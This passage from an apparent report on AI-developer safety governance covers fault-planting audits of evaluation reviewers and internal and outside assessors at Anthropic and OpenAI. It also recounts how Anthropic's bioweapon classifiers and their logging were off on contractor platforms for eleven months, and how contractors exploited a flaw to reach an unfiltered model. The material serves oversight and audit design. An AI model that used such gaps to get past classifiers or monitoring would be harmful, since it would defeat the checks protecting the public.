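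Zurich's managers had let a temporary convenience become routine, and there are signs of a similar risk in nuclear power, where managers can come to budget for only the minimum staff required for safety. At the US plants in a staffing study for the NRC, the specifications required only the legal minimum number of licensed operators. The plants usually had more staff than that, but they were trying to cut costs, and the NRC noted that this could reduce future staffing.

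A developer can resist this by setting each waiver to expire automatically in its computer system. Renewing one should require a new request with new reasons, and a more senior person should decide. Only a board committee should be able to grant any further renewal. The company can also spend the vacant post's salary on outside reviewers, so that leaving the post empty doesn't save money.

A company should also count each waiver separately. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* describes a repair by a four-person crew working in two alternating teams. A manager has to decide only once that the job justifies waivers, but the plant must report a separate waiver for each person, for each limit exceeded, in each work period. If all four workers exceeded one limit in two periods, the plant would report eight waivers. By the same logic, the AI developer should tell its board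 about eight waivers rather than one "temporary staffing arrangement".

Strict limits could also lead people to hide a shortage. A tired reviewer may find it easier to sign a report she has barely read than to explain why she needs a waiver. Asking for a waiver should therefore take only a few minutes, and managers should not count it against her. The company should treat signing an unread report as much more serious than asking for a waiver.

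Urgent repairs need an exception to the limit on waiver renewals, or an expired waiver could prevent operators from fixing a gap in a filter. The exception could cover only changes that restrict what a model may do, and require a review the next working day.

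## Checking that the separation still holds

A developer can divide the duties in a safety review properly in January and find in December that one person is both writing and approving tests. Someone may have kept access rights from a previous role, or a reviewer may have stopped reading transcripts because nobody ever asked about them. Nobody is alerted to changes like these, so the developer has to check for them. The people who run the review every day shouldn't be the only ones checking, because they are used to how it works.

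### Planting faults in live reports

The most direct test is to plant faults in evaluation reports and count how many the reviewers catch. Planting them in old reports, as suggested earlier, shows what reviewers can find when they know they are being tested. To learn what they find in routine work, the developer has to plant faults in reports in the normal queue.

In the hypothetical twelve-person team, an internal auditor might plant faults in 20 reports over a year. She could remove some transcripts from one report and add to another a conclusion that its scores don't support. The reviewers know that she does this, but not when. She keeps a private list of the faults, and the system blocks sign-off on each altered report until she has restored the original, so that the approver doesn't base a real decision on a planted fault.

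Suppose the reviewers catch 17 of the 20, or 85 per cent. With so few faults, their true catch rate for faults of this kind could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test can rule out a review that has collapsed, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. It also detects gradual decline poorly. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 the next year, the fall from 85 to 70 per cent could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the auditor would need to plant about 120 faults each year, when the team receives only about 400 reports.

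A small developer will learn more from which faults its reviewers miss than from how many they miss. If they miss, say, three faults, and all three are reports that lack transcripts, the reviewers probably aren't comparing the reports with the logs, and the developer can correct that within a week.

The auditor can also test access rights by asking people to try to break the rules. An evaluator tries to approve her own test, an engineer tries to delete a log entry, and a former evaluator tries to open the review of a test he wrote. The system should block every attempt. This takes about an hour and needs no statistics, because a single success proves that the separation has failed.

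### Comparing what two reviewers found

When two reviewers examine the same report separately, the developer can estimate how many real faults they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer has found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two-thirds. If she finds two-thirds of all faults, her 10 faults imply a total of 15:

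total faults ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the reviewers found 14 different faults (12 + 10 − 8) out of an estimated 15, so they probably missed one. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the number of faults they both found. With seven in common, the estimated total would be about 17, with two missed, and with six it would be 20, with four missed.

The method assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so the estimate will be too low if the reviewers are alike. For example, the report might have 20 faults, six of which neither reviewer could find because the evidence was not in the files they received. Of the other 14, one reviewer could still find 12 and the other 10, with 8 found by both. The estimate would again be one remaining fault, when there were six.

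If the reviewers read mostly different transcripts, as recommended earlier, the estimate will instead be too high, because they will find few faults in common. The developer should apply the method only to material that both reviewers read.

Planted faults can show how far to trust the estimate. If the auditor plants 20 faults in material that both reviewers read, and the estimated total based on the reviewers' overlap on those faults is only 15, the reviewers probably tend to miss the same faults. The estimate for real faults is then likely too low as well.

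### Warning signs in the records

The records that a review produces anyway can reveal problems more cheaply, although most signs have more than one explanation.

| Sign in the records | What it may mean | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The same account did the work and approved it | The system doesn't enforce a forbidden pair | Whether people with separate accounts sign at each other's request |
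| Someone used a waiver after it expired | A temporary gap has become normal | How often people skip a check without asking for a waiver |
| Reviewers spend less time on each report | They are skipping steps | Whether the reports got shorter or the tools got faster |
| Approvers overrule more objections | The reviewers have lost influence | Whether the objections were sound |

Only the first sign proves a breach by itself, but the auditor can use the others to decide where to look. If the typical review time has fallen from eight hours to five, she can read a few reviews from before and after the change and compare how many failed attempts the reviewers reran. She should also look at individual reviews, because the average can be five hours even if one reviewer opened and approved a 60-page report in 11 minutes.

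A reviewer who never objects will not appear in the last row. If one report in 20 has a serious fault and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of such faults, she would object to 4.5 per cent of reports on average. She would have about a 1 per cent chance of passing 100 reports in a row, or about six months of reports at four a week. A reviewer who does this may have stopped looking for faults, or the evaluators may have improved. Planting a few faults in the reports she receives would help to show which explanation is right.

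These figures lose their value if managers use them to judge staff. A reviewer whose bonus depends on her hours or her objections can inflate them by leaving a report open while she is away or by objecting to trivial errors. It is better to give the figures to the auditor and keep them out of pay decisions.

### A filter that did not run for eleven months

Records can't reveal a problem if the fault that disables a safeguard also stops the system from recording anything. Anthropic found such a fault in the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case, which Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August.

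Anthropic introduced these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. In Anthropic's words, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

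The remaining safeguards were also weak. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The Next Web did not report how Anthropic discovered the gap or who was responsible for checking that the classifiers covered these platforms. Another developer would most need to know these two facts. If a scheduled check found the gap, the check works but should happen more often. If someone found it by luck, there may have been no check. If nobody was responsible for checking, the fault lies in the list of duties, as it did in the misconfigured evaluations of 2026.

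Two simple checks could have found the problem. Testing the classifier itself would not have, because a classifier can recognise every dangerous question even if none reach it. The first check is to set the filter to block a harmless test question, send that question through every route to the model, and confirm that the system blocks and logs it each time. The second is to compare the number of exchanges on each platform with the number that the classifiers processed. The contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so a classifier count of zero would have been hard to miss. Someone other than the filter's designer should do both checks, using a list of routes that the designer did not write.

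Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and its own teams had written on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is reassuring, but reading a random sample of the conversations the model had not marked would have shown how much it missed.

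The gap also undermined an earlier sign-off, the February 2026 Risk Report, which Anthropic published while the classifiers were off. Anthropic now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from very low to low. It also concluded that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is right, because finding one safeguard switched off is evidence about how well the company checks its other safeguards.

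An outsider's tip in April 2026 exposed a second failure on the same platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A well-publicised address for outside tips is therefore an easy and useful addition to a company's own checks.

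Anthropic did not have to publish all this. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of the company after reading what it disclosed, but he was assuming it had not left out the worst, which readers can't check from a company's own account.

### What internal auditors add

Internal auditors can test whether the separation still holds, if they have enough access. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they could identify risk management practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate understanding of the risk. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee who knew that a filter was off might be reluctant to tell the manager who had switched it off, but could tell an auditor who reports to the board.

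Schuett also notes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The last of these limits may matter most in AI. An auditor who can't judge a transcript will fall back on confirming that a signed review exists, which would have revealed nothing about the Sydney nurses' checks. Capture is easier to prevent. The board, not the chief executive, can set the head of audit's pay and decide on dismissal, and the company can bar the head of audit from later taking a management post.

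Schuett cites some studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud. These are associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes four choices for a developer that wants internal audit, the first of which is what to audit. Auditors can examine the model and its tests, the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, or governance, such as who may release a model and who may overrule an objection. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheap and stay valid for longer. In Anthropic's case, an audit of the model or of governance might well have missed the gap, since the classifiers existed and the policy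 called for them. An audit of the surrounding systems that included a test on live traffic would have had the best chance of finding it.

The second choice is whether to employ the auditors or hire a firm. Staff auditors keep secrets inside the company but are less independent of it. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employed head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This would suit the twelve-person team, because its company would hardly have enough audit work for a full-time expert in biological weapons.

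How often to audit depends on how quickly things change. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure showing that developers were releasing major models about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only about once every three releases. A fault that began the day after a yearly audit could last 12 months, slightly longer than Anthropic's gap, while quarterly audits would limit it to about three. But frequent audits take time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. A developer can reduce that burden by automating the simplest checks, such as a daily comparison of the two counts of exchanges, and saving the interviews and transcript reading for a yearly audit.

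The last choice is what auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information: policies and organisation charts, internal reports and control designs, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. The first two describe how the company believes its safeguards work. Auditors need the other two to check whether the safeguards do work that way, but anyone who can read the logs and code could also leak them. The company can reduce this risk by letting auditors read the most sensitive material only in a closed room or for a fixed period.

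Anthropic's August report gives an example of what wide access can reveal. The company gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The Next Web reports that the model produced three criticisms in 24 minutes. One was that part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and another was that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. They came from the kind of records that human auditors would need, although a Claude model reviewing a report on Claude models is not an independent check, as the model itself wrote.

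### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Internal auditors still work for the developer, so it also needs outside assessors. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that such assessors give it additional protection against "self-confirmation".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy restricts who may review a Risk Report from outside. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a romantic relationship with, or living with anyone at Anthropic. The organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

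The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They have to protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The outside reviewers, like the board, normally give their opinion after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews completed before the board and the trust do theirs.

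The main weakness is that a full review is rarely required. Anthropic must commission one only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable. The trust can request a review of any report, but The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so.

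Anthropic has also sought outside reviews voluntarily. METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report's section on the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out how heavily Anthropic's conclusion relied on the small staff survey mentioned earlier. The update took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published it alongside the original review and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see whether a reviewer softened its opinion after hearing from the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of that report.

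The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures could confirm that experts drafted the February report, that colleagues commented on it and that two executives approved it, even if the report overlooked platforms with 50,000 users.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Later that month, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. One, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), was that the company should have time to fix what assessors found before they published it. On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

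Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read selected tests and many transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

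Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal models. A reader could therefore learn that the tests work on a released model without learning whether they work on the more capable one that OpenAI's staff are using. Transluce has some protection against abuse of these terms, because it will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and it can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report.

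Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics have also objected to limited access across the whole programme. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages.

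OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Some restrictions are reasonable, because an outsider with an employee's access could leak a model or a trade secret. But security explains screening the assessors better than it explains choosing which employees they interview, because that choice also affects what they hear.

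Apollo also may not publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the announcement that Zvi quotes. If an employee said that a manager had ignored a reviewer's warning, the best independent evidence might be the messages between the manager and the reviewer, which Apollo can't read. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

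Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They may hold a grudge, but they also know the programme well. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi reports that the stated grounds for the dismissals involved improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

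Assessors also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face investigators had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The new assessments last much longer but are narrow. METR had proposed a broad survey, but its assessment will cover a single training run, within which it will choose its own priorities.

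In the voluntary White House accord, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, ITPro reports. Zvi points out that none of the four pilot assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This first round will therefore not show whether reviewers at OpenAI can still stop a release. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but not on its scope.

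### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

An assessor who finds a serious fault may lose money, access or a future job by reporting it. The two companies' terms protect against some of these losses.

| | Outside reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
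| Who pays | The policy doesn't specify | Transluce bears its own staff costs, while OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace |
| Who decides on access | The policy guarantees a nearly complete report | OpenAI |
| What the assessor may publish | Anything that isn't confidential | A report without results on internal models or information that OpenAI has redacted |
| What happens afterwards | Anthropic can choose someone else for the next report | The pilot ends after six weeks, and a second assessment depends on a further agreement |

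Transluce has removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. But it still needs OpenAI's consent for the longer assessment they plan to start in early 2027, so OpenAI could end the relationship without dismissing anyone, as it can with members of its Safety Advisory Group. Goodfire is even less independent. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but OpenAI should treat it as extra help for its researchers rather than an independent check.

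Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations like Transluce. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. In his reading, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. He also objects that an assessor's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot address an assessor's hope of being invited back. Anthropic's listed minimum conditions don't mention former employees or job offers either, though its general ban on conflicts of interest could cover them.

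OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between a company and the body that checks it. Such a period can do more than disclosure, because a job offer made during the assessment is worth less to an assessor who has to wait a year before joining the developer. If she only has to disclose the offer, readers learn that her judgement may be biased but can't tell by how much.

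An outside assessor's hope of being invited back is harder to remove, because only the developer can provide access to its unreleased models. The developer can reduce this influence by agreeing to terms in advance. The hypothetical developer might sign a two-year contract with an assessor that covers every major release, pay a fixed fee at the start of each year, and let only a committee of its board end the contract early. The assessor would be free to publish the committee's reasons for ending it. After two years, the developer would have to choose a different assessor, so neither side could gain from a renewal. The two contracts could overlap to give the new assessor the months it would need to learn the systems.

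A law requiring audits would have to settle the same points. If a developer may choose its auditor, set the fee and replace the auditor at will, it can obey the law and still avoid a critical report.
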